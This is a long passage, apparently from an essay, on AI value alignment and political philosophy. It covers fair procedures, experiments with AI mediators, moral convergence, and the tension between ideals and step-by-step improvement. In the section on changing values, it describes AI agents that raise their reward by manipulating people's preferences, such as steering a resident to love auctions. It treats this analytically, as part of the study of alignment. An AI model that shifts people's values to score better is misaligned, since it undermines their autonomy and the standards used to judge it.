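Part of the problem goes away if people choose the procedure before they know whom it will favour. Football captains can agree to toss a coin because neither knows how it will land. The town could likewise adopt a voting rule before anyone proposes a direction. Residents would still disagree about fairness, but they would no longer have a personal stake in the answer. That probably makes agreement easier, although people who believe in rule by experts might never agree with people who believe in majority rule.

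People may not need to agree on which procedure is fairest, because Gaus's test can apply to procedures and doesn't require that agreement. If having no common rule is worth 1 to everyone, each group does better under either A or B than with no common rule. Every resident then has reason to go along with either voting rule, even one they consider second best. If having no common rule is worth 2.5, group 2 has reason to refuse instant runoff, because A is worth only 2 to its members. So the regress stops if having no common rule is bad enough for everyone. That is probably true for many questions about roads and clinics, but it may not be for questions about abortion or religion, where some people would rather have no common rule than the wrong one.

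Neither reply will persuade someone who thinks that other people's acceptance doesn't matter. A defender of caste may see no reason to justify anything to the people at the bottom. As Gabriel acknowledges, the search for fair principles starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. The fair-process view is therefore itself a moral view, not a neutral way of choosing among moral views. That limits who will accept it, but it still has a large following, since people who disagree about God, markets and animals can all share its starting conviction. A fair process is useful mainly because people still disagree, though some philosophers hope that enough reflection would end all disagreement.

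### Two early experiments

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested two of these ideas on people in the UK. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a game in which four players harvested trees from fields of different density, with help from an AI assistant. The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed these players were people. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players with dense fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others already knew.

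In four of the five studies, participants behind this veil were more likely to give priority to the disadvantaged. In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times those of participants who knew their fields. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no clear effect. Perhaps people need the principles described to think about fairness, but the phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have prompted some of the generosity in the other studies.

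Afterwards, the researchers assigned participants to a new field and asked which principle they would choose in another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now do better under the other principle. Among them, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil stuck to their choice, compared with 30 percent of the others. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle.

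Weidinger and colleagues also found that participants' remarks about fairness predicted their choices far better than their attitudes to risk did. But participants made these remarks while explaining a choice they had already made, so some may only have been describing it. Political orientation predicted little, which suggests that the method might work for people with different politics. But Rawls's veil also hides people's moral beliefs, while this one hid only which field each participant had, so the studies are better evidence about self-interest than about opposed values. They also offered only two principles, although earlier experiments had found support for maximising the total while guaranteeing a minimum. Gabriel, one of the researchers, later developed the fair-process account with Keeling.

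Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator and tested it with people who held opposed opinions. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The 5,734 participants, mostly in groups of about five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

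Each participant first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined these rankings using a voting rule under which near-copies of a statement don't split the vote. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to draft revised statements for another vote. In three sets of groups, between 64 and 68 percent of participants' final choices favoured the revised statement over the original.

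In a separate test with 75 groups, one member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the others preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, but participants endorsed the AI's more strongly even after Tessler and colleagues accounted for length. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat a professional.

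Groups were also less divided after using the mediator, which didn't happen when participants only read one another's opinions. But endorsing a statement is easier than accepting a decision. A group can agree on a 126-word statement about the voting age without anyone gaining or losing a vote, but whichever direction the town chooses, some residents will wait longer for a doctor. *Computation and Deliberation*, a comment in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. The participants wrote to a machine and not to one another, so they had little chance to form such relationships.

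The later essay on AI mediation reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. It also warns that the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which could misrepresent their preferences. Designers can adjust a minority's weight by changing the rule that combines the predicted rankings. An earlier version of the system tested several such rules, from one that counted everyone equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. If the town used this mediator to help it choose a direction, someone would have to pick the rule before residents started writing.

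## Whether values would converge, and which changes of value are improvements

If enough information and reflection would lead all three groups in the town to favour the same direction, the town might do better to look for that direction than to bargain over A, B and C. Whether such a direction exists depends partly on what moral claims are about and partly on how people's values would change if they thought for longer.

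### What a guide would be looking for

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, which are true whatever anyone thinks. If realism is right, all 100 residents could prefer A and be wrong. Someone guiding the town should then treat a vote as evidence of which direction is best. But realism gives the guide no special access to moral facts, so it doesn't entitle her to overrule the residents just because she feels sure.

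On ideal-advisor views, something is good for a person if a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want it for her as she actually is. A guide who accepts this should give residents information and help them correct mistakes. But each resident has her own advisor, and the advisors may disagree. MacAskill suggests that people who reject moral realism can read "the correct moral view" as the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. That works well for one person, but in the town it gives 100 sets of preferences, which may not match.

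Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning produces. Many philosophers read Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection this way. On this view, the guide's job is to get the procedure right, because no fact about the best direction exists independently of it. Kantian constructivists think that reasoning commits everyone to some of the same principles, whatever they care about. Humean constructivists, such as Sharon Street, think the result depends on the values people start with.

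Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or community. "Free bidding is unjust" might be true by the standards of the next village and false by the town's, so a guide has to specify whose standards she is using. Relativism need not support tolerance, though people often assume it does. If the town's standards allow it to send its traffic through the village at night, the villagers have, under relativism, no shared standard to appeal to.

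None of these positions settles whether people would agree. A realist might think moral facts are too hard for anyone to discover, and a relativist might expect communities to become more alike.

### The argument that reflection would end disagreement

The case for convergence goes roughly as follows:

1. Many disagreements about what to do are really disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society.
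2. Other disagreements come from bias or bad reasoning.
3. With enough information, time and reasoning ability, people would correct these errors.
4. So people would eventually agree about what to do.

The conclusion follows only if all disagreement comes from differences in factual knowledge or errors in reasoning. Two people might know the same facts, reason flawlessly and still care about different things.

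The best-known use of the argument is a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. He illustrated the basic idea with someone who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. An AI that knows where the diamond is serves him better by giving him box B.

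Most of the work is extending this from boxes to values. The AI would predict what people would want if they learned more and grew up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky didn't assume people would agree about everything, but if their extrapolated wishes agreed about very little, the AI would have little to act on.

### How likely convergence is

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill conclude that the kind of convergence they consider looks unlikely. It would require most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to be motivated by that view to bring such a future about. They also assume that the target is narrow, so a future could be far better than the present and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

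People already agree widely that health, wealth and autonomy are good. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can all want them. A hedonist and a preference theorist will both cure a patient's malaria. But if they could redesign her life completely, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the preference theorist would consider a poor life. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same place and walk 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

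Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The decline of slavery and the spread of democracy look like better evidence, because people seem to have learned something. But people who grew up with modern values would naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Forethought says liberal values might instead have spread because of who won particular wars, because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade have reasons to conform. None of these causes would necessarily continue once machines did most of the work. Past progress also depended heavily on people protesting against their own mistreatment, which the 200 million or so chickens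 that people slaughter each day can't do.

Advanced AI might help by settling factual disputes and pointing out plain errors. It could also simulate a person's reflection from many starting points. But people would still choose which advice to ask for, and politicians today usually choose advisors who share their outlook. People might also ignore the result. Few would decide against buying their partner a birthday present because they learned that, after countless years of reflection, they would conclude that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's and that they shouldn't spend the money.

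Greater wealth might make people more generous, since a second yacht improves their lives less than the first. But Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of what they could give without their wealth shrinking. People can also have selfish or ideological wants that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

Forethought's main argument is a dilemma about moral realism. If realism is true, moral truth could draw people towards the same beliefs, but the correct view would probably strike most of them as alien. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, they may prefer not to find out what they ought to do. Otherwise, they may find out and carry on as before.

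If moral realism is false, people may find their own considered values easier to act on, but they have less reason to expect others to share them. They could agree if there were one correct way to idealise everyone's values, but an antirealist has little reason to believe in one. People who each reflect in the way they prefer will differ over which intuitions to keep, which arguments to trust and how far to move from their present views. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

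The first half of the dilemma is open to doubt, because a realist who thinks ordinary moral judgements are mostly accurate has no reason to expect moral truth to be alien. The second half seems right about distant futures, where small differences in aims could lead to very different uses of a galaxy. It matters much less for the town, because two utilitarians who disagree about the best possible experience can both prefer shorter waits at the clinic.

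Forethought gives no probability of convergence, but MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be 5 to 10 percent as good as it could be, up from less than 1 percent in an earlier book. The increase reflects both the chance that people will agree and the possibility that those who disagree could trade. But trade works poorly between people who want the same resources for incompatible uses. For example, two religious groups that each want every temple for their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats could also undo the gains from trade, and if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct view.

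Forethought recommends acting mostly as if broad convergence is possible, because that is the case in which a person's effort matters most. If many people would converge under good conditions, she could do far more by helping to create those conditions than she could by seeking power for her own values in a world without convergence. Even a hundredfold increase in an ordinary person's power would leave her with a tiny share of the future. This argument doesn't make convergence any more likely.

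### Progress as a quilt

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers should stop relying on the assumption that ideal reasoners would eventually agree. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call this assumption the "axiom of rational convergence" and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think researchers can likewise build an account of safe AI that treats disagreement as permanent.

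Their central image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt rather than to seeing something true and deep more clearly. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the courts, traffic laws, legislatures and habits of compromise that let them live together. On this view, people can accept a judge's ruling without agreeing with it, because they respect the court, fear the police or are simply used to doing so.

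For AI, this means letting communities adapt systems to their own standards and spreading authority over those standards among users, developers, platforms and regulators. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in a technical support assistant, even if both run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues think a single system for every setting has to be bland enough for the least forgiving setting.

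Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because nobody has ever reasoned under the ideal conditions he had in mind. The evidence is more useful to a guide, who has to deal with people as they are. Leibo and colleagues also observe that people disagree even about apparently universal goals once someone spells them out. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but people disagree about what they may sacrifice for survival and which parts of human life they must preserve, and some cultures rank sacred values above survival.

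Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativism. They say that the content of norms varies, but that people can study the methods of coexistence rigorously. This reply shows that some institutions keep the peace better than others, but not whether that peace is just. One of their examples of such a method is the US government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. But coercion and habit had also sustained segregation, so people need a reason besides stability to prefer one order to the other. Leibo and colleagues partly supply one by accepting widely shared condemnations of extreme acts, such as war crimes, as principles that protect pluralism. Those principles would help the victims of a massacre more than people at the bottom of a peaceful caste society.

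### Competition between communities

A patchwork also has to last, and some critics expect competition to reward communities that drop whatever doesn't help them win. Suppose ten communities start with equal resources. Nine of them care for people who produce nothing, and grow by 3 percent a year. The tenth stops providing this care and grows by 5 percent. It will own about 43 percent of everything after 100 years and 84 percent after 200, without attacking anyone. Even if a treaty requires every community to run a hospital, the tenth can build the cheapest one that passes inspection.

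The critics think AI will make this worse, because communities that hand more decisions to capable AI agents may grow faster than communities that keep people in charge. Each step could look harmless, and people might notice only after many of them that their wishes no longer had much effect.

Defenders of a plural order reply that communities can act together against one that breaks the rules, and that rules can change what is profitable. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though some uses did not yet have cheap substitutes. The restrictions gave manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes. Critics answer that these chemicals mattered far less to the economy than AI does. It is also probably easier to check what a chemical plant produces than how much control a firm has given its software.

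The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Leibo and colleagues also think the main danger is one party gaining overwhelming power, and they want institutions that can detect and punish attempts to do so. Such institutions require communities to agree at least that nobody may take over. Communities in the quilt can disagree about God, fairness and family life, as long as none of them is trying to absorb all the others. The plural order therefore needs communities to converge on a few enforceable norms, which is much less than converging on values.

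### When a system changes the values that judge it

People's values change through reflection, but also because people get used to the rules and machines around them. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system's actions influence the values by which people will later judge it. The name comes from research on predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him more interest, which makes default more likely.

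Großmann suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to accept AI systems that act on their own initiative. Behavior that oversteps an agent's role today might then seem appropriate in ten years.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes such cases formally. In the standard model of AI decision-making, a system takes an action, the state of the world changes and a fixed function determines the reward. The paper replaces this with a "dynamic reward" model,

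M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions and Θ is the set of values a person might have. R_θ is the reward function that goes with values θ. The transition function, T, gives the probability of each combination of next state and next values, given the present ones and the AI's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and different values can give the same step different rewards.

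Suppose an agent plans a year for a resident who likes quiet evenings. Each month, it can leave her alone, which she values at 6, or enter her in auctions, which she values at 2. After one month of auctions, she comes to love them, and from then on she values a month of auctions at 9 and a month of quiet at 1.

| Values used to score the year | Leave her alone | Promote auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Her values at the time | 72 | 101 |
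| Her original values | 72 | 24 |
| The values auctions would give her | 12 | 108 |

An agent that maximises the first row will promote auctions, because the easiest way to please her is to change what pleases her. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence of this kind. An agent that always used her original values would leave her alone. But suppose the agent arranged piano lessons, which bored her for a month and then became the joy of her life. An agent loyal to her original values would never have let her begin. The figures could be exactly the same as for the auctions, so the table can't distinguish manipulation from education.

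An agent also has to distinguish a change of values from a temporary compromise. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because her manager told her to. They think people often compromise briefly and then return to their values over time. An agent that learned only from those negotiations might wrongly conclude that the employee had stopped caring about honesty. But Tzeng and Dignum also say that behaviour shapes values, so she could stop caring about honesty if she made such compromises often enough.

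### Fitting values to norms

An organisation can try to manage changes in values. Ajmeri and colleagues want to guide systems towards value-norm equilibrium, where members' values and the organisation's norms agree. One way is to revise the norms, for example by dropping a vaccination rule when a pandemic ends. The other is for members to reflect on their values, which may lead them to rank those values differently or notice one they hadn't put into words.

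Ajmeri and colleagues think a system needs both to revise its norms and to have its members reconsider their values. An organisation that only revises its norms may end up trying to meet passing or eccentric demands. If members never reconsider their values, it may need increasingly rigid or complicated rules. They also propose looking for two tipping points, one at which changed values trigger a revision of norms, and another at which a norm produces a lasting change in values.

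The second tipping point makes it easy to satisfy the definition in the wrong way. Suppose the town adopts free bidding and then uses schools and advertisements to convince everyone that people who can't afford an appointment don't deserve one. The residents' values now match the norm, so the town is in equilibrium by the bare definition, just as it would be if it had dropped the bidding because residents thought it unfair.

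The paper doesn't discuss indoctrination. Ajmeri and colleagues say that reflection should be transparent, keep people involved, and support equilibrium "without undermining autonomy and pluralism", but they don't explain how to tell when someone's autonomy has suffered. They also want measures that distinguish people who have internalised a norm from people who follow it because they fear punishment. Such measures would expose a town that ruled by threats, but they would count successful indoctrination as a good sign, because it also produces internalised norms. Ajmeri and colleagues' remark that near-equilibrium can be enough, and that some disobedience may be desirable, is more useful. If nobody in the town ever objected to the bidding, that would be a reason to examine how residents had come to accept it.

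### Testing a change of values

An endorsed change is a change in someone's values that they have good grounds to accept as an improvement. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used Aesop's fable of the fox to show why satisfaction isn't good enough grounds. The fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and he doesn't want them. He is now satisfied, but only because he gave up a desire he couldn't fulfill. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive.

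Four more cases help to test possible criteria:

- A resident's agent feeds him selected stories for a year until he loves free bidding. It also persuades him that being steered like this was good for him.
- A man who grew up despising immigrants works alongside some, reads about their history and becomes ashamed of his old views. His younger self would have refused to change.
- A climber loses the use of her legs. Some years later, she loves singing in a choir more than she ever loved mountains.
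- A man finds it expensive to care about his sick sister. He asks a therapist to help him stop, understands the treatment and is glad when it works.

Most people would probably say that the second and third of these people have good grounds to accept their new values, while the fox, the steered resident and the brother don't. The table compares that judgement with three tests.

| Case | Good grounds? | Approves afterwards | Would have approved beforehand | Open process and a real alternative |
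|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fox | No | Yes | No | No |
| The steered resident | No | Yes | No | No |
| The former bigot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The injured climber | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The brother | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The residents' later approval doesn't help distinguish these cases, because all five approve. A process that can change someone's values may also change his opinion of the process, and the steered resident's agent made sure that it did. The moral graph study asked participants whether characters in its stories had become wiser. Asking the resident's neighbours a similar question about him would help only if the same influence hadn't reached them too.

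Requiring approval beforehand protects the steered resident, provided nobody had manipulated him earlier. It also fits Elster's distinction between adaptation, which happens to people without their noticing, and deliberately planning one's own character. Someone who knew the grapes would always be out of reach might sensibly train herself to stop craving them. But the test lets a person reject anything she might learn on the basis of her present values. Under this test, the bigot would have stayed as he was, and the brother's change passes because he asked for the treatment.

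The third test concerns the process of change. The person must understand how the change is happening, be able to stop it and have a real alternative. Elster defended the last condition by arguing that if someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped the want. The test explains well what went wrong for the fox, and the bigot can pass it by learning from experience. But the climber's love of singing fails because she had no choice about her injury. The conditions are also hard to meet in childhood, since nobody can choose her first language or understand how her parents are shaping her.

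We could instead ask whether people would keep their new values if the lost option came back. The fox would probably want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch, but the climber might go on singing even if a surgeon restored her legs. We would still need to require that the process is open, because the steered resident might keep his love of bidding whatever options he had.

None of these changes deals with the brother's case. His mistake is in what he came to value, not how he came to value it, so the only way to exclude him is to judge that his sister's illness matters. A realist can say that he has lost sight of a fact. A Humean constructivist may have to look for something else he values that still gives him a reason to care, and a relativist can condemn him only by some community's standards. A test for endorsed change can therefore catch many kinds of manipulation without a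 theory of what is valuable, but excluding cases like the brother's requires one.

The town could apply part of this. Suppose that ten years after it chose B, nearly everyone prefers the assembly. The town could let one district bid freely for three months, then see whether its residents want to keep bidding. If they gladly returned to the assembly, that would be some evidence that their support for it wasn't like the fox's contentment. If they wanted to keep bidding, the result would be harder to interpret, because three months of auctions might have given them a new taste for winning.

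## Choosing a direction without knowing the destination

The town's residents may care about different things by the time it reaches any destination it picks today. That makes detailed plans for the distant future risky, but the town still has to decide what to do next year. It could choose the best direction available without deciding what a perfect town would be like. This works only if people can tell that one option is better than another without knowing what would be ideal.

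### Better without best

Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, argues that people can judge which of two options is better without knowing what the best possible one would be. Nobody has to identify the perfect picture to judge a Picasso against a Dalí, and knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Mary Wollstonecraft could oppose slavery in the eighteenth century without a theory of the perfectly just society, which would have required many other reforms too. Sen calls this approach comparative and contrasts it with the "transcendental" approach of Rawls and others, who start by asking what a perfectly just society would be like.

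Sen also argues that knowing the ideal isn't enough to compare options. Suppose everyone agrees that in an ideal town nobody waits for a doctor and nobody's agent spies on the neighbours. One option has short waits and a lot of spying, and another has long waits and no spying. Both fall short, but we can't tell from the ideal which shortfall is worse. Someone has to weigh waiting against privacy, and once she has, she can compare the two options directly.

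A series of comparisons may never identify a best option, because some pairs may have no clear winner and rankings can form a cycle, as the majority's do in the town. Sen thinks a partial ranking is still useful, because people can agree that ending mass hunger would make a society more just even if they can't rank every alternative. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, grants that ordering the alternatives from less to more just would be enough for practical choices.

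The main reply is that today's improvement can affect which improvements are possible later. Stemplowska (2014), in *Sen's Modest Justice*, gives the example of installing an acceptable dictator. This might make a society more just now but could also damage the political culture that a stable democracy needs. If full justice requires democracy, the improvement may be a mistake. She says that choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí would also be different if the chosen painting were supposed to lead to an even greater one.

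Another of Stemplowska's examples supports Sen more than she suggests. A physics lab has nine men for every woman and can hire more women. Some people think the ideal lab would have equal numbers, while others think it would only need enough women to prevent discrimination in future hiring. Both ideals favour hiring women now. Stemplowska concludes that ideals can support our comparisons, which seems right, but the lab can also decide to hire more women without settling which ideal is correct.

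The philosopher A. John Simmons used mountains to explain the worry about later improvements. If height stands for justice, someone who only walks uphill will stop at the top of whatever hill she started on. To reach the highest peak, she may need to know where it is and walk downhill for a while.

### The theory of second best

Even if the town knew the ideal, it might be unable to reach it. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that trying to get as close as possible to an unreachable ideal can make things worse.

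Suppose one firm runs all of a town's taxis. At a price of £p, residents take 10 − p thousand trips a month. Each trip costs the firm £2 and causes £3 of noise damage in the next village. An economist might recommend two reforms: charge £3 a trip for the noise, and let in competitors until the price falls to what a trip costs them. The table shows the total monthly gain to riders, firms, villagers and the town's treasury, in thousands of pounds.

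| | No noise charge | Noise charge |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 12.0 (price £6) | 9.4 (price £7.50) |
| Many firms | 8.0 (price £2) | 12.5 (price £5) |

The two reforms together produce the best result, but either reform alone is worse than neither. The single firm sets a high price for its own profit, and this happens to spare the villagers some noise. If the town lets in competitors but can't charge for noise, residents take thousands of trips that are worth less to them than the firms' costs and the harm to the villagers combined.

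Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains the general result. Describe each option by the quantities of n goods. Let F be the value of an option, and let G = 0 be a limit on which combinations of goods are possible. At the best option, every good i satisfies

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ,

where Fᵢ is the value of a little more of good i, Gᵢ is how much of the limit it uses up, and good n is a reference good. The left side is the rate at which people could swap the two goods without gaining or losing, and the right side is the rate at which the economy can produce one instead of the other. If the two rates differed, shifting production would help.

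Now suppose something prevents good 1 from meeting its condition, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ for some k other than 1. Maximising F under this extra restriction gives new conditions for the other goods:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = cᵢ × Gᵢ / Gₙ.

The correction cᵢ depends on good i's effect on the broken condition. It usually differs from 1, so the best available option usually breaks the original conditions for the other goods too. The exception is when F and G are separable, which means roughly that the goods don't interact, and that would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products.

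Political theorists have mostly taken the theorem as a warning about institutions. In Robert Goodin's example, someone's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, she may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford shares two of the ideal's three features. Wiens argues that the theorem can also apply to abstract principles. Suppose we judge a society by multiplying its scores for freedom, equality and security. If the society can't achieve the ideal balance between freedom and equality, the ideal balance between freedom and security may no longer be the right aim.

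Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the second-best theorem concerns the rates at which goods trade off, so the best available option may still contain the ideal amount of some of them. He also suggests that goods that matter in themselves are separable, so their values add up. If more of each is always better, the best available society is plausibly the one closest to the ideal, provided we measure closeness in those goods.

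That seems right, but it leaves little use for the ideal. If values add up, the society with the smallest total shortfall from the ideal is the one with the largest total value. We could find it by comparing the total value of the available societies, as Sen recommends, without describing the ideal.

### A landscape of social worlds

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus turned the mountain metaphor into a model. Each "social world" is a possible set of institutions. Its height is a score for how just it is, and worlds with more similar institutions are closer together.

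If the landscape has a single smooth peak, Sen is right that people only need to keep climbing. If it is so rugged that similar worlds have unrelated scores, a map is useless unless it is extremely precise. So an ideal can help people navigate only if the landscape is moderately rugged, with several peaks but some correlation between the scores of similar worlds.

The political scientist Scott Page illustrated the model with a society that must organise ten areas of life. It can run each one through a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D), which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible arrangements. Page supposed that one of them is ideal and compared it with two others.

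| Arrangement | Institutions | Differences from the ideal | Justice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | MMMBBBDDDD | 0 | 100 |
| x | MMMBBBDDMB | 2 | 80 |
| y | MMDMMMBBBB | 8 | 90 |

A society that moved from x to y would become more just but much less like the ideal.

Gaus calls the resulting dilemma, between a gain now and a move toward the ideal, "The Choice". His example has four areas: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. At present, a bureaucracy controls public goods and markets control the rest (BMMM), for a score of 50. A democratic socialist thinks the ideal is to leave private goods to markets and decide the rest democratically (DMDD), for a score of 100. Letting people vote on public goods would bring the society closer to that ideal. But if markets still set incomes, the rich might dominate the vote, and the score could fall to 40. Putting a bureaucracy in charge of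 incomes might raise the score to 60 by making them fairer, but the socialist considers rule by experts a step away from self-government.

The landscape has several peaks because institutions interact. Suppose the town allocates appointments by medical need, and residents have unequal amounts of money. It could switch to auctions, give everyone equal vouchers to bid with, or do both.

| | Unequal money | Equal vouchers |
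|---|---|---|
| Allocation by need | 6 | 5 |
| Auctions | 3 | 9 |

Auctions alone would favour the rich, and vouchers alone would cost money to run and buy nothing. Both together would make things better, but either one by itself would make things worse, so the town is on a local peak. This couldn't happen if the institutions didn't interact, because vouchers would then change the score by the same amount with or without auctions. If the two changes together were an improvement, at least one of them would be an improvement alone.

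A town could try to escape local peaks by considering several changes at once, but the number of combinations rises quickly. With 20 institutions, there are 190 ways to change two together and 4,845 ways to change four. The effects of an unfamiliar combination are also hard to predict. Will Wilkinson recalls in the Niskanen Center's *How political idealism leads us astray* (2016) that his ideal was once a stateless society. To keep it as his guide, he had to pretend he knew that competing private defence agencies wouldn't band together and set up a new, more oppressive state.

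Gaus adds that people would almost certainly reassess their ideal as they got nearer to it. But he doesn't conclude that everyone should take only small steps. He compares the search to research at a manufacturer where most teams make small improvements to the current product and a few try something radical. Sony's engineers could have kept improving the Betamax video recorder without ever arriving at a laser disc.

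### How other people's views help and hinder

People who see the landscape differently can help one another off local peaks. By a simple count, the present arrangement in Gaus's example and the one with bureaucratic control of incomes each differ from the ideal in three of four areas. The socialist considers the bureaucratic one further away because she dislikes rule by experts. Someone else might see any public control of incomes as a step toward democratic control. He could then take the 10-point gain and believe he was also approaching the ideal, so he wouldn't face The Choice.

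But the more differently people see the landscape, the harder it is for them to use one another's discoveries. Gaus imagines a radical atheist who thinks an evangelical Christian belongs in an asylum, and an evangelical who thinks just as little of the atheist. Neither will listen to the other's proposals for society. They may still learn from each other indirectly, if the evangelical talks to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist.

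Gaus therefore recommends an "Open Society", whose rules let people with different ideals live together and explore them. The town might allow one neighbourhood to try auctions with vouchers while the rest watched. The others would gain evidence about how the combination works, but they could still disagree about whether it was an improvement.

### Where the heights come from

Wiens (2017) argues in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* that the landscape obscures this disagreement. Gaus's model gives every world a justice score, with very little explanation of how anyone could justify the score. Wiens compares the scores to the Human Development Index, which combines figures for each country's life expectancy, education and income. Anyone can read the resulting ranking, but someone first had to decide what to measure and how to combine the measurements.

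In the town, those decisions determine which direction is highest, so the inspector couldn't identify it from a perfect map of all three directions alone. A is highest if height means total welfare, and C is highest if it means the welfare of the worst off.

Wiens adds that Gaus justifies the Open Society much as other philosophers justify their ideals. Gaus assumes that people disagree deeply and can't predict the effects of big reforms. He then argues that some arrangements, including markets and private spheres in which people may do as they like, are best at accommodating disagreement while keeping people accountable to shared rules. So the Open Society is the best of a limited set of options by particular standards, and someone who cared more about equality might prefer another option.

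Gaus replies that on this account every search for the best available option ends in an "ideal", which makes ideals too easy to find. He thinks of an ideal as something like Thomas More's *Utopia*, an imagined society that people try to build. He also says he deliberately left the scores unexplained so that his model would cover ideals of every kind. This is a fair defence of the model, since it can be useful whatever the scores measure. But it doesn't defend the Open Society against people who would score societies differently.

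### Valuing the whole course

Accepting a decline now to reach a better state later also harms the people who live through the decline. Suppose each resident's welfare over four periods would be 6, 6, 6 and 6 on one course and 3, 5, 8 and 10 on another. Someone who looks only at the last period will choose the second course, which also has the higher total, 26 compared with 24. But a third course of 1, 1, 2 and 10 ends at the same level with a total of only 14, so welfare in the last period is a poor guide to the value of the whole course.

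The order of the first two courses depends on how much later welfare counts. With a discount factor of 0.7, welfare counts 30 percent less for each period of delay. The steady course is then worth

6 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.49 × 6 + 0.343 × 6 ≈ 15.2,

and the rising course is worth

3 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.49 × 8 + 0.343 × 10 ≈ 13.9.

The steady course is better unless the discount factor is above about 0.85.

Most philosophers who discuss this deny that welfare matters less just because it comes later. A child's pain in 2060 will be as bad as a child's pain today. Uncertainty is a better reason to discount. Suppose that after each period there is a 30 percent chance that a new mayor cancels the rising course for good and returns everyone to 6. The expected total for the rising course is then about 22.7, compared with 24 for the steady course. The steady course is ahead by the same margin as with the discount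 factor, even though later people's welfare now counts just as much.

A destination matters mostly because people may stay there for a long time, but both calculations stop after four periods. If residents had 6 in every later period on the steady course and 10 on the rising one, the rising course would be ahead by the sixth period, even with a discount factor of 0.7.

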